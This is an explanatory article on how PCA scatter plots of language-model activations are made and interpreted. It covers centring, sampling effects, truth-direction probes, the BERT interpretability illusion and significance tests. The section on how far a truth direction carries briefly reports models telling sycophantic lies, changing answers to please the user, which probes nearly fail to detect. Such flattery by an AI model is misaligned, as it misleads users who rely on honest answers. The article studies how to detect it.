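# Coloured PCA plots of model activations: what they show about learned representations, and what they do not

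## How is a coloured projection of a model's activations made?

A coloured projection is a scatter plot of a neural network's internal states. Each point stands for one input, or for one word within an input, and its two coordinates summarise the hundreds or thousands of numbers that the network computed there. The colour marks something the researcher knows about the input, such as the month it names or whether the sentence is true. If the colours fall into separate groups, or run in order along a curve, this suggests that training has arranged the network's internal states by that property. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, routinely make such plots, often as a first look at their data. They usually compute the two coordinates with principal component analysis (PCA), which is a linear method. t-SNE and UMAP are newer, nonlinear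 alternatives.

Making one of these plots involves a choice at almost every step, and much of what a reader can infer from the plot depends on those choices.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A neural network computes in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. An activation is the list computed at one layer for one input. A list of $d$ numbers is a vector, which can be treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space, so distances and directions between activations have their ordinary geometric meaning.

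Language models need a little more explanation, because they keep many such vectors at once. The model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then maintains a separate vector for every token position. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector starts out as an embedding, a learned vector for the token in question. Every layer then computes something and adds the result on top. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At position $t$, after layer $\ell$, it is

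$$x_t^{(\ell)} = e_t + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} f_t^{(j)},$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding and $f_t^{(j)}$ is whatever layer $j$ added at that position. Attention layers bring in information from other positions, so the vector at the last word of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. The other main kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

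A language model produces many activation vectors for a single sentence, and any one plot is made from a selection or average of them. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) recorded six vectors per token in every block of two models, GPT-2 and LLaMa. A block is one attention layer plus one MLP, each preceded by a normalisation step that rescales its input. The six vectors are the outputs of the two normalisation steps, the attention layer and the MLP, plus the residual stream after the attention output is added to it and again after the MLP output is added. For LLaMa, with 32 blocks and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens, this comes to about 25 million vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

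PCA uses the data to choose which directions to plot. One could plot two of the 4,096 numbers against each other instead, but single coordinates of the residual stream are no more meaningful than other directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with all the weight matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

### From recorded vectors to a plot

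One example is a class exercise on puns in *Week 4*, teaching material from a Northeastern University course. Students take 20 to 30 puns and as many ordinary sentences, run each one through a model, and record the residual stream at the final token, where a pun's punchline comes. They do this at layers 5, 15 and 25 and make a separate plot for each layer. Each plot therefore starts from $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one per sentence, all from the same layer and the same position.

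The next step is to subtract the mean, $\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$, from every vector, which moves the centre of the cloud of points to the origin. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix $X_c$, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. The covariance matrix is then

$$S = \frac{1}{n} X_c^\top X_c .$$

Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. (Many programs divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which changes no direction and no percentage.)

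PCA now looks for the direction along which the points spread out most. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the variance of the points along $v$ is $v^\top S v$. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint $v^\top v = 1$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$S v = \lambda v ,$$

so $v$ must be an eigenvector of $S$, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the variance along it is the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is the first principal component, PC1. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to PC1, and the process continues in this way until the variance runs out.

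Two more quantities complete the plot. The score of point $i$ on component $k$ is its coordinate along that direction,

$$z_{ik} = v_k^\top (x_i - \bar{x}),$$

and the explained variance of component $k$ is its share of the total,

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

Jolliffe and Cadima use "principal component" only for the new variable, meaning the whole column of scores, and call the entries of $v_k$ loadings. Machine-learning texts mostly use the term for the direction $v_k$, and the later literature on activations does too.

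Software usually computes the singular value decomposition of the centred data, $X_c = U \Sigma V^\top$, which exists for every matrix, instead of building the covariance matrix, which for LLaMa would have nearly 17 million entries. The columns of $V$ are the principal components, and the rows of $U\Sigma$ hold the scores. The singular values $\sigma_k$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ give the variances through $\lambda_k = \sigma_k^2/n$ (*Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications*, 2023).

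The last step is to plot each sentence $i$ as a dot at $(z_{i1}, z_{i2})$ and colour it. In the exercise, puns get one colour and all other sentences get another. PCA does not use the colours, so recolouring the dots by sentence length would not move them. The left-right orientation of the plot is also arbitrary. If $v$ solves the eigenvector equation, so does $-v$, and two programs may therefore return mirror images of the same plot.

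The pun exercise also has far fewer points than dimensions, as is common in this line of work. Fifty centred points span at most 49 dimensions, regardless of how many entries each vector has. Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023), in *Principal Component Analysis*, give a medical example in which 63 tumours, each with 2,308 gene measurements, yield 62 dimensions. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that in this situation a sample's components can differ greatly from those of the population. A second batch of fifty sentences might give a rather different picture, which is easy to check by plotting one.

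### Eight points by hand

As a small example, suppose each of a network's activations consists of only three numbers, and eight sentences cover every combination of three properties: English or French, past or present tense, and true or false. The first number is $+3$ for English and $-3$ for French, the second is $+1$ for past and $-1$ for present, and the third is $+0.5$ for true and $-0.5$ for false. The eight activations are then the points $(\pm 3, \pm 1, \pm 0.5)$.

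Their mean is zero, so centring changes nothing. The variances of the coordinates are $3^2 = 9$, $1^2 = 1$ and $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Because every combination occurs exactly once, each product of two different coordinates averages to zero, and the covariance matrix is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors are the three axes. The total variance is 10.25, so PC1 (language) accounts for $9/10.25 = 87.8\%$, PC2 (tense) for $9.8\%$ and PC3 (truth) for $2.4\%$. A plot of PC1 against PC2 has four visible dots.

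| Position in the plot | Sentences at that position |
|---|---|
| $(3, 1)$ | English, past: one true, one false |
| $(3, -1)$ | English, present: one true, one false |
| $(-3, 1)$ | French, past: one true, one false |
| $(-3, -1)$ | French, present: one true, one false |

Colouring the points by language shows a clean split between left and right, and colouring them by tense shows a split between top and bottom. Colouring them by truth shows no pattern, because a true and a false sentence lie exactly on top of one another at every position. The third number, which the plot leaves out, separates true sentences from false ones without error. Most readers would still take the plot to be missing little, because it accounts for 97.6% of the variance.

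It may look like cheating that each property has a coordinate to itself. It makes no difference to PCA. Rotate the cloud by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two numbers, so that both now mix language with tense. The upper left part of the covariance matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are $5 + 4 = 9$ and $5 - 4 = 1$. The percentages are the same as before, and so is the plot, up to a flip of the axes. This is the reason PCA suits the residual stream, where nobody expects a property to sit in one coordinate.

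The choice of sentences matters much more. If we remove the four French sentences, the first number becomes constant. PC1 is then tense, with 80% of the variance, and PC2 is truth, with 20%, so true and false sentences now separate in the plot. The imaginary network and its activations for the remaining four sentences are unchanged.

Or suppose the experimenter keeps only English sentences in the past tense and French ones in the present. Language and tense now always vary together, and PC1 points along $(3, 1, 0)$, a blend of the two that recolouring the plot cannot separate. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) makes the general point that principal components describe a dataset and may not line up with the factors that generated it. In the full set of eight they line up because the design was balanced and the three properties had different variances.

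Preprocessing can change the picture just as much. Greenacre and colleagues call centring mandatory, while Jolliffe and Cadima note that some fields run PCA without it. Ning and colleagues omit it to preserve the position of the origin. Suppose we add 10 to the third number of all eight activations, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. With centring, the plot stays the same. Without it, the method ranks directions by their average squared value instead of their variance, and the third coordinate comes first with $100.25$ out of $110.25$, or about 91%. The first axis now separates the activations by truth (at 9.5 and 10.5), the second separates them by language, and tense is now the feature that disappears.

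Standardising means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Greenacre and colleagues recommend it for variables in different units, such as years of life expectancy and a score between 0 and 1, because otherwise the variable with the largest numbers dominates. Standardising the eight points turns them into the corners of a cube. All three eigenvalues are then equal, which means that the variance is the same in every direction and the choice of principal axes is arbitrary.

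With real models, the adjustments tend to concern the lengths of vectors. Ning and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the vector at the first position of a text is so much longer than the others that it squashes everything else in the plot together, so they leave it out of many of their plots. Vectors also grow longer from layer to layer. To show all layers in one plot, they first scaled every vector to length 1, because otherwise the long vectors of the late layers dominated all other variation. They fitted PCA to all the vectors but, to reduce clutter, plotted only averages over texts or positions. These decisions are defensible, but a reader who doesn't know about them would misjudge how tight the groups are.

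### What the projection keeps and what it loses

PCA amounts to a rotation followed by throwing coordinates away. The rotation is harmless. Rafalab's *Dimension Reduction*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with the heights of pairs of twins: turning the cloud by 45 degrees puts most of the variability on one axis and leaves the distances between points as they were. With all $d$ scores in hand, the squared distance between two activations is

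$$\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{d} (z_{ik} - z_{jk})^2 .$$

The plot keeps only the terms for $k=1$ and $k=2$. None of the other terms can be negative, so two points are at least as far apart in the full space as they are in the plot. Points that are close together in the plot may still be far apart in the full space. In the example, the true and false sentences are plotted at the same point but lie a distance of 1 apart, along a direction the plot leaves out.

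A linear projection sends straight lines to straight lines or single points, and midpoints to midpoints, so it cannot bend a line or split a group in two. If there is a gap between two clumps of dots, there is also a gap in the activations, but dots that mingle in the plot may or may not come from activations that mingle. t-SNE and UMAP can bend lines and split groups, so a gap in their plots may not exist in the activations.

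Explained variance measures how much of the data's spread a projection keeps. Averaged over all pairs of points, the squared distance is twice the total variance, so a plot that explains 30% of the variance displays 30% of the average squared distance. Greenacre and colleagues relate spread to loss using a right-angled triangle whose corners are a data point, its projection onto the plane, and the centre of the cloud. The distance from the data point to the centre is fixed, so by Pythagoras the plane that spreads the projections out most is also the plane closest to the data. They add that both axes should have the same physical scale, which plots of activations often ignore. If a program stretches PC2 to fill a square, squared distances on the page no longer correspond to the explained variance.

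But PCA is optimal only with respect to variance, which may not be what matters. In *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, Shlens (2014) lists among the method's assumptions that directions of large variance hold the interesting structure and those of small variance hold noise. This is reasonable in his example of a ball on a spring filmed by three cameras, because the ball moves a lot and the cameras shake a little. It is less obviously reasonable for a language model, because a later layer can multiply a small difference by a large weight.

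### Four terms for what lies beyond the plot

In the example, language, tense and truth are generative properties, which are variables in the process that produced the data. The experimenter knows their values because she built or labelled the sentences. Plotting the activations is one way to look for a generative property in them, though there are more direct ways.

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a property from the whole activation. In the example, a probe with weights $(0, 0, 1)$ and a threshold at zero correctly labels all eight sentences as true or false, although the PCA plot showed no difference between the two groups. With thousands of dimensions and few examples, a probe can fit almost any labels, so its accuracy is meaningful only on held-out examples, which were not used to train it.

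A label-fitted projection is a plot whose axes were chosen using the labels. Greenacre and colleagues show how much this can change a plot, using 63 tumours of four types. In the ordinary PCA plot, the types overlap substantially. When they fit the plane to the averages of the four types instead, the regions occupied by the types no longer overlap. The two kinds of plot look alike, so readers can only tell which one they are looking at from the caption or the methods section.

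Plots and probes can reveal structure in a model's activations, but they don't show whether the model uses it. A causal intervention tests this by changing the activations in a running model and measuring the effect on its output. For example, *Talking Heads*, a paper on how transformer layers pass information to one another, describes a three-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's activations and reports that moving an activation within it can change which list item the model picks out by position.

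### From Elman's network to classroom exercise

Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling developed PCA in the first decades of the twentieth century. Researchers have applied it to the activations of language-processing networks since at least 1991, when the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman published *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*. Elman trained a small recurrent network, which feeds its own previous state back in with each new word, to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict well, the network has to retain the information that "boys" is plural through the clause "who Mary chases".

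The state of the network was a vector of 70 numbers, one for each hidden unit. Elman saw no reason why the dimensions of interest should coincide with single units. His method, described in a footnote, is still standard. He ran the training set through the frozen network, saved the hidden activations, computed their covariance matrix, and took its eigenvectors in order of their eigenvalues. He then traced individual sentences word by word in the new coordinates. PC2 marked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and its plural counterpart, the two paths stayed apart until the main verb and then converged, at the point where the subject's number stops being useful. A plot of PC1 against PC3 separated verbs that require an object from verbs that cannot take one. Elman plotted PC1 against PC11 to show how the network handled nested clauses.

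Elman picked his components, including the 11th, after inspecting the paths along various dimensions. With 70 to choose from, it is easy to find one that seems to track something in a handful of sentences. However, he reports that the pattern for nested clauses held for all sentences of the same grammatical form. He also noted that PCA is linear, while later stages of a network may combine the components nonlinearly, so the analysis could give an incomplete picture of the computation. His plots used word labels and connecting lines where a paper today would use colour.

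The plot that made the genre popular shows static word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word regardless of context, so it involves no activations in the strict sense. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) trained 1,000-dimensional vectors to predict neighbouring words in text, then projected those for a set of countries and their capitals onto two principal components. Countries gathered on one side and capitals on the other, with roughly parallel lines from each country to its capital. Training had included no supervised information about what a capital city is, as the caption stresses, and the result was striking at the time. But the researchers chose which words to plot. When half of the points are countries and the other half are their capitals, the difference between the two has a good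 chance of being one of the largest sources of variance, much as tense moved up to PC1 once the French sentences were removed.

The procedure has since become routine. Ning and colleagues automated every step from text to finished plot, using blue for the outputs of attention layers, red for those of MLPs, and lighter shades for later layers. The two colours occupy distinct regions in the middle blocks of both GPT-2 and LLaMa. Colour here represents a part of the network rather than a property of the text, but the plot works the same way. To study the effect of a token's position, they kept six components and plotted all 15 pairs. The positions trace a clear pattern in every pair for GPT-2, but the pattern fades in the later pairs for LLaMa, a difference that a single plot of PC1 against PC2 would not have shown.

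The Northeastern course sets aside twenty minutes of class for the PCA plots of puns. Students compare layers and discuss whether the two colours separate cleanly. They then subtract the average activation of the ordinary sentences from that of the puns, and check whether the resulting direction also sorts sentences left out of the calculation.

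## What does a clear separation of colours establish?

Suppose the plot in the pun exercise shows puns on the right and ordinary sentences on the left. We can conclude that, for these sentences at this layer, a flat boundary divides most of the puns' activations from the others, and that the difference between the two groups accounts for much of the spread along the plotted axes. The cause might be something that merely goes with puns in this batch, such as sentence length, but the inference is otherwise sound. Because PCA placed the dots without using the colours, the separation is also less likely to be due to chance than a probe's success on its own training examples.

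### From a gap on the plot to a percentage

If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the size of the gap determines both the variance share and the accuracy. Take two groups of equal size, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ on PC1 and means $d$ standard deviations apart. Each mean lies $d\sigma/2$ from the centre, so the variance along PC1 is $\sigma^2$ within the groups plus $d^2\sigma^2/4$ between them. The property therefore explains

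$$\frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4} = \frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

of the axis. A threshold halfway between the means gets a point wrong only if the point strays more than $d/2$ standard deviations from its own mean towards the other group. The accuracy is then $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a gap of four standard deviations, this gives $16/20 = 80\%$ of the axis and an accuracy of $\Phi(2) = 97.7\%$.

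| Gap between means, in standard deviations | Share of the axis explained | Accuracy of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 69% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 97.7% |
| 6 | 90% | 99.9% |

When the group means are two within-group standard deviations apart, the property explains half of the variance along the axis. A histogram of all the scores still has only one hump, so without the colours a reader would not guess that there were two groups.

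The shares in the table are shares of the variance along one axis. If PC1 explains 30% of the total variance and the property explains 80% of the variance along PC1, the visible gap accounts for 24% of the total.

This accuracy is a lower bound for the best linear probe on the same data, because a threshold on PC1 is itself a linear probe, with the entries of $v_1$ as its weights. A better probe also uses the other components, and even a small contribution from them can help. Scores on different components are uncorrelated, so the shares of variance that the property explains in each can be added. Suppose it explains 10% of the variance in PC7, where the groups lie only two thirds of a standard deviation apart and the colours look thoroughly mixed. Adding this to the 80% from PC1 gives 90%, which is equivalent to a gap of six standard deviations, and the best linear classifier is then right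 99.9% of the time. Probes are usually fitted by logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that, for two normal groups with a common covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and unlimited data, this method finds the best linear classifier, whose direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the group means. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which both groups vary widely, and those are often the directions PCA ranks first.

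### When the colour stands for something else

Suppose a model's activations reflect the length of a sentence but not whether it is a pun. Of 100 puns, 80 are long, and of 100 ordinary sentences, 20 are long. The plot shows two clumps, with 80 puns and 20 ordinary sentences on the right, and 20 puns and 80 ordinary sentences on the left. If the dots are coloured by pun, this looks like a real but slightly noisy pun axis. Colouring them by length makes the split perfect. Looking at one clump at a time also helps, because the long puns and the long ordinary sentences are mixed together.

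The students could also balance the data by collecting 50 long puns, 50 short puns, 50 long ordinary sentences and 50 short ones. The two clumps would stay where they are, but each would be half puns, so the axis between them would no longer separate puns from ordinary sentences. If every pun in the first collection had been long and every other sentence short, recolouring the plot by length would have shown the same two groups, and the students would have needed new sentences to tell whether the clumps reflected puns or length.

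A rival explanation can also be a property of the activation vectors themselves, such as their length. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) plotted the activations of Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, for 85 statements that were coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. At layer 12, PC1 explained 92.2% of the variance, but its scores correlated at 0.99995 with the lengths of the vectors, so this variance almost entirely reflected vector length. When Lee scaled every vector to length 1, PC1's share fell to 26.1%.

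Lee also trained linear probes to tell coherent statements from the rest and compared them with classifiers that used only surface features of the text. The best probe, at layer 18, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier using only the number of tokens reached 0.54, and those using word or letter patterns reached at most 0.52. Length and vocabulary are therefore poor explanations for the probe's accuracy. But Lee wrote every coherent statement as a control for an incoherent one, so coherence coincides with a statement's role in the experiment, which Lee lists as an open confound.

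In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) rewrote 653 requests in several framings, such as documentation or an institutional matter. They probed the models' activations for whether the reply was restrained or read a lot into the user's state of mind. The wording of the prompts alone predicted a good part of this. When they tested probes on a framing left out of training, balanced accuracy was still roughly 0.72 to 0.83, depending on the model. Some of the signal therefore carries over to unfamiliar phrasing, though less than the ordinary probe scores suggested.

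### The true/false plots

Colouring by truth is probably the most closely studied case. Marks and Tegmark recorded the residual stream of LLaMA-2 models at the full stop of short statements, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements separated in the first two components in several datasets.

Truth appears on PC1 partly because of the choice of sentences. Each dataset used a single template, so little besides truth varied. For comparisons between numbers, Marks and Tegmark used only numbers from 51 to 99, because the sizes of the numbers dominated the top components when small ones were included. When they recorded activations at the last word instead of the full stop, the plots sometimes showed clusters of sentences ending in "China", whether true or false. These precautions are sensible, but in a random sample of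 web text, PC1 would probably reflect topic and style instead.

Plausibility alone doesn't explain why true and false statements separate in the plots, although true sentences tend to be likely ones. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text, so recolouring by probability would give much the same picture. For negated city statements, the correlation was $-0.63$. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives France the highest probability of any country, but that ending makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance at picking out true statements on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

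When Marks and Tegmark plotted statements about cities together with their negations, true statements separated from false ones in each set, but along different axes. The two axes pointed in opposite directions in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, were at right angles in later layers, and eventually aligned.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, account for this with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement on topic $i$ as

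$$a \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P ,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean for the topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false statements, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative and $-1$ for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The other direction, $t_P$, reverses when the sentence contains "not". Subtracting false from true gives $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones, and the dot product of these two differences is

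$$4\left(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2\right).$$

If $t_P$ is longer, the two sets separate in roughly opposite directions. If $t_G$ is longer, they separate in roughly the same direction, and if the lengths are equal, the directions are perpendicular. One formula therefore covers all three arrangements Marks and Tegmark saw. It also explains why a plot of affirmative statements can't reveal the problem, because $p$ never changes there and only the sum of the two directions matters.

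On topics left out of the fitting, $t_G$ classified both affirmative and negated statements well, while $t_P$ classified the affirmative ones correctly and almost all the negated ones incorrectly. Bürger and colleagues then averaged the activations of true and false statements separately within each topic and ran PCA on the averages. For affirmative statements alone, PC1 explained about 60% of the variance. When negated statements were included, the first two components together explained more than 60%, and their cosine similarities with $t_G$ and $t_P$ were 0.87 and 0.93 (1 would mean the same direction). These percentages can't be compared with those of an ordinary plot, because the averaging used the labels and removed most of the variation unrelated to truth.

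These results came from a single layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction became dominant. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements classified those statements almost perfectly but mislabelled nearly all negated ones. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a temporary stage in the computation.

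### How far a truth direction carries

Other recent tests change the kind of statement, and the results are mixed. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth in a 70-billion-parameter model: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes for any one kind worked well on the others. On sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to suit the user, they nearly failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

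The position of the lie also matters. Probes in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) carried over to short conversations ending in a lie, but did very poorly on longer ones in which the lie came earlier. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues reworded statements to look less and less like the models' training text while keeping their meaning, and concluded that the separation depends on superficial resemblance to that text. When Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty, a probe trained on counting claims about two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Even putting "Is the following correct?" in front of a simple factual statement produced a truth direction almost perpendicular to the original.

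There may still be a common direction, since a single probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their domains together performed well on every one, including the sycophantic lies. They also found that the angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they give similar results. Their activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably in fewer than 100, so two probes can differ in thousands of weights that hardly affect any score. Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the differences in how well probes transferred, while a version weighted by the data's covariance accounted for 98%. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) studied the correctness of models' own answers and found mostly near-perpendicular probes. Those angles should be interpreted with caution, but the probes also mostly failed to transfer, and that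 finding doesn't depend on the angles.

### The illusion in BERT

The experimenters studying truth knew which property they were looking for. People often instead inspect the examples at the far end of an axis and then give the axis a name. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show how misleading this can be. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and took one 768-number vector per sentence from the last layer. For a given direction, they then listed the ten sentences from each collection that lay furthest along it.

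The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated one coordinate, called neuron 221, asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia reported events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each list alone looks like good evidence that the neuron has a clear meaning, but the three lists suggest different meanings.

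To find out how common this was, annotators looked at lists of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were extreme or randomly drawn. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons. They also found one for 27 of 33 random directions, which would not be expected to have a meaning, and for 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. A typical neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. A principal component is also a direction in the same space, so there is the same reason to doubt patterns in the sentences at its two ends.

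Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier can tell them apart with high accuracy. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so the few sentences farthest out in any direction resemble each other.

Some directions have a stable meaning. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the sentences into fifths by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. In a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In all four collections, 1.9% did. Chance would produce practically none, so these trends are real, but fewer than one in ten of the trends found in a single collection held up in all four.

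The remedy is to project a second dataset onto the axes from the first. Marks and Tegmark did this with the axes from their statements about cities, and PC1 also separated true statements from false ones in several other datasets, some much more varied.

### The sample sets the axes

The number of examples of each kind affects which axes PCA picks, even when the kinds stay the same. Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, makes this point about genetics, where researchers routinely plot people's genomes and colour the dots by population. He built four artificial populations in which every individual consists of three numbers: Red is $(1,0,0)$, Green $(0,1,0)$, Blue $(0,0,1)$ and Black $(0,0,0)$. Black is 1 away from each of the other three, but with equal sample sizes PCA puts the three primary colours at the corners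 of a triangle and Black in the middle, 0.82 from each.

Elhaik then changed only the sample sizes.

| Red | Green | Blue | Black | Primary colour closest to Black in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 200 | Blue |
| 10 | 200 | 50 | 200 | Red |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | 200 | Red |
| 300 | 200 | 300 | 300 | Green |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 2,000 | Blue |

In his telling, rival research groups use these plots to prove that Black descends from Blue, Red or Green. In every row, the supposed ancestor is the primary colour with the smallest sample. A group with few members adds little variance along the direction that sets it apart, so PCA assigns that direction to PC3, which the plot doesn't show. For the first row, the covariance matrix shows that PC1 and PC2 explain about 42% and 38% of the variance, and PC3, which is almost exactly the blue axis, explains the other 20%. Black and Blue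 are therefore 0.07 apart in the plot, although their true distance is 1.

With real genomes, Elhaik could make Europeans or East Asians look like a mixture of other populations by changing the sample sizes. He concludes that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need re-evaluation, which is a broader claim than the colour example supports. The plots in that example are all accurate projections, and the error comes from assuming that points close together on the plot are also close in the data.

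*Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, posted on GitHub by dshriner, reworks the colour example to separate PCA's rotation from the information lost by dropping axes. An earlier mathematical analysis, *Separation of the largest eigenvalues in eigenanalysis of genotype data* (2013), called PCA a robust way to learn about population structure and noted that $K$ populations produce $K-1$ large eigenvalues after centring. Four colours therefore need three components, so any two-dimensional plot of them loses some information.

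Uneven sampling can hide a gap between groups but, since PCA is linear, it can't create one. What the sample decides is which gaps get onto the first axes. If a fraction $q$ of the examples belongs to one group, the earlier formula for the share becomes

$$\frac{q(1-q)\,d^2}{1 + q(1-q)\,d^2}.$$

If puns and ordinary sentences form equal groups four standard deviations apart, the difference between the groups accounts for 80% of the variance along the pun direction. If only one sentence in twenty is a pun, it accounts for 43%, even though the activations for each kind of sentence are the same. The pun direction may then drop to PC3 or lower. Whether PC1 represents puns therefore depends on both the model and the mixture of sentences.

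### Two hundred plots

Most researchers look at more plots than they publish. Five components can be paired in 10 ways, so colouring each pair by 20 different properties makes 200 plots. If none of the properties is related to the activations, about 10 of the 200 plots will pass a test at the 5% level. The plots share components, so the false positives may occur together, but the average is still 10. Repeating this at 35 depths, the number Lee tested with probes, would raise the average to 350. A search can also go beyond the first five components, as Elman's PC11 shows.

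A label-permutation test compares a separation with what chance would produce. The analyst chooses a number that describes the separation, such as the accuracy of the best threshold on PC1, then repeatedly shuffles the labels among the points and recomputes that number. If $b$ out of $B$ shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. PCA does not need to be rerun for each shuffle.

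When a plot has few points, the colours can separate cleanly by chance. Eight points, four of each colour, can be coloured in 70 ways, and 2 of these (2.9%) separate the colours perfectly along PC1. If a straight dividing line at any angle counts, at least 8 of the 70 (11%) separate them.

The simplest correction for a search is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 200 plots needs a p-value below 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This is stricter than necessary when the plots' results are correlated. An alternative is to shuffle all 20 properties together, make all 200 plots from the shuffled data, keep only the best score, and repeat this many times. The best real plot then has to score higher than the best shuffled plot usually does.

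Lee's probe result is an example of the first method. The 85 statements came in 17 families, each with one coherent and four incoherent variants of a sentence. Because variants of one sentence are hardly independent, Lee shuffled labels only within families. None of 1,999 shuffles matched the real accuracy at layer 18, which gives $p = 1/2000 = 0.0005$. Multiplying by 35 to correct for the number of depths gives 0.0175.

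A permutation test does not rule out confounds. In the pun example, shuffling the colours breaks their link with sentence length as well as with puns, so an axis that tracks only length easily passes the test. Shuffling colours only among sentences of similar length controls for length, but not necessarily for other confounds.

### Picking the real plot out of a line-up

It isn't always obvious which number to compute. For example, a viewer may notice a ring of red dots around a blue cluster, which no threshold on PC1 would separate. The line-up test relies on a viewer's judgement instead. The researcher makes 19 copies of the plot with shuffled colours, puts the real one at a random place among them, and asks someone who has never seen it which of the 20 stands out. If the colours are unrelated to the positions of the dots, that person has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the real plot. In that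 case, if five viewers each see a fresh set of shuffled copies, the chance that three or more choose correctly is about 0.1%.

The BERT annotations suggest that people need this kind of check. Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets of sentences, and one of them did in another 11, so at least one person saw a pattern in more than half of the sets.

Like the permutation test, a line-up has to account for any search that came before it. If the real plot is the best of 200, each decoy should be the best of 200 plots with shuffled colours. Colours with a natural order, such as months or dates, need a different kind of decoy. PCA can produce smooth curves from ordered data by itself, so the real plot would stand out from shuffled ones even if PCA alone produced its curve.

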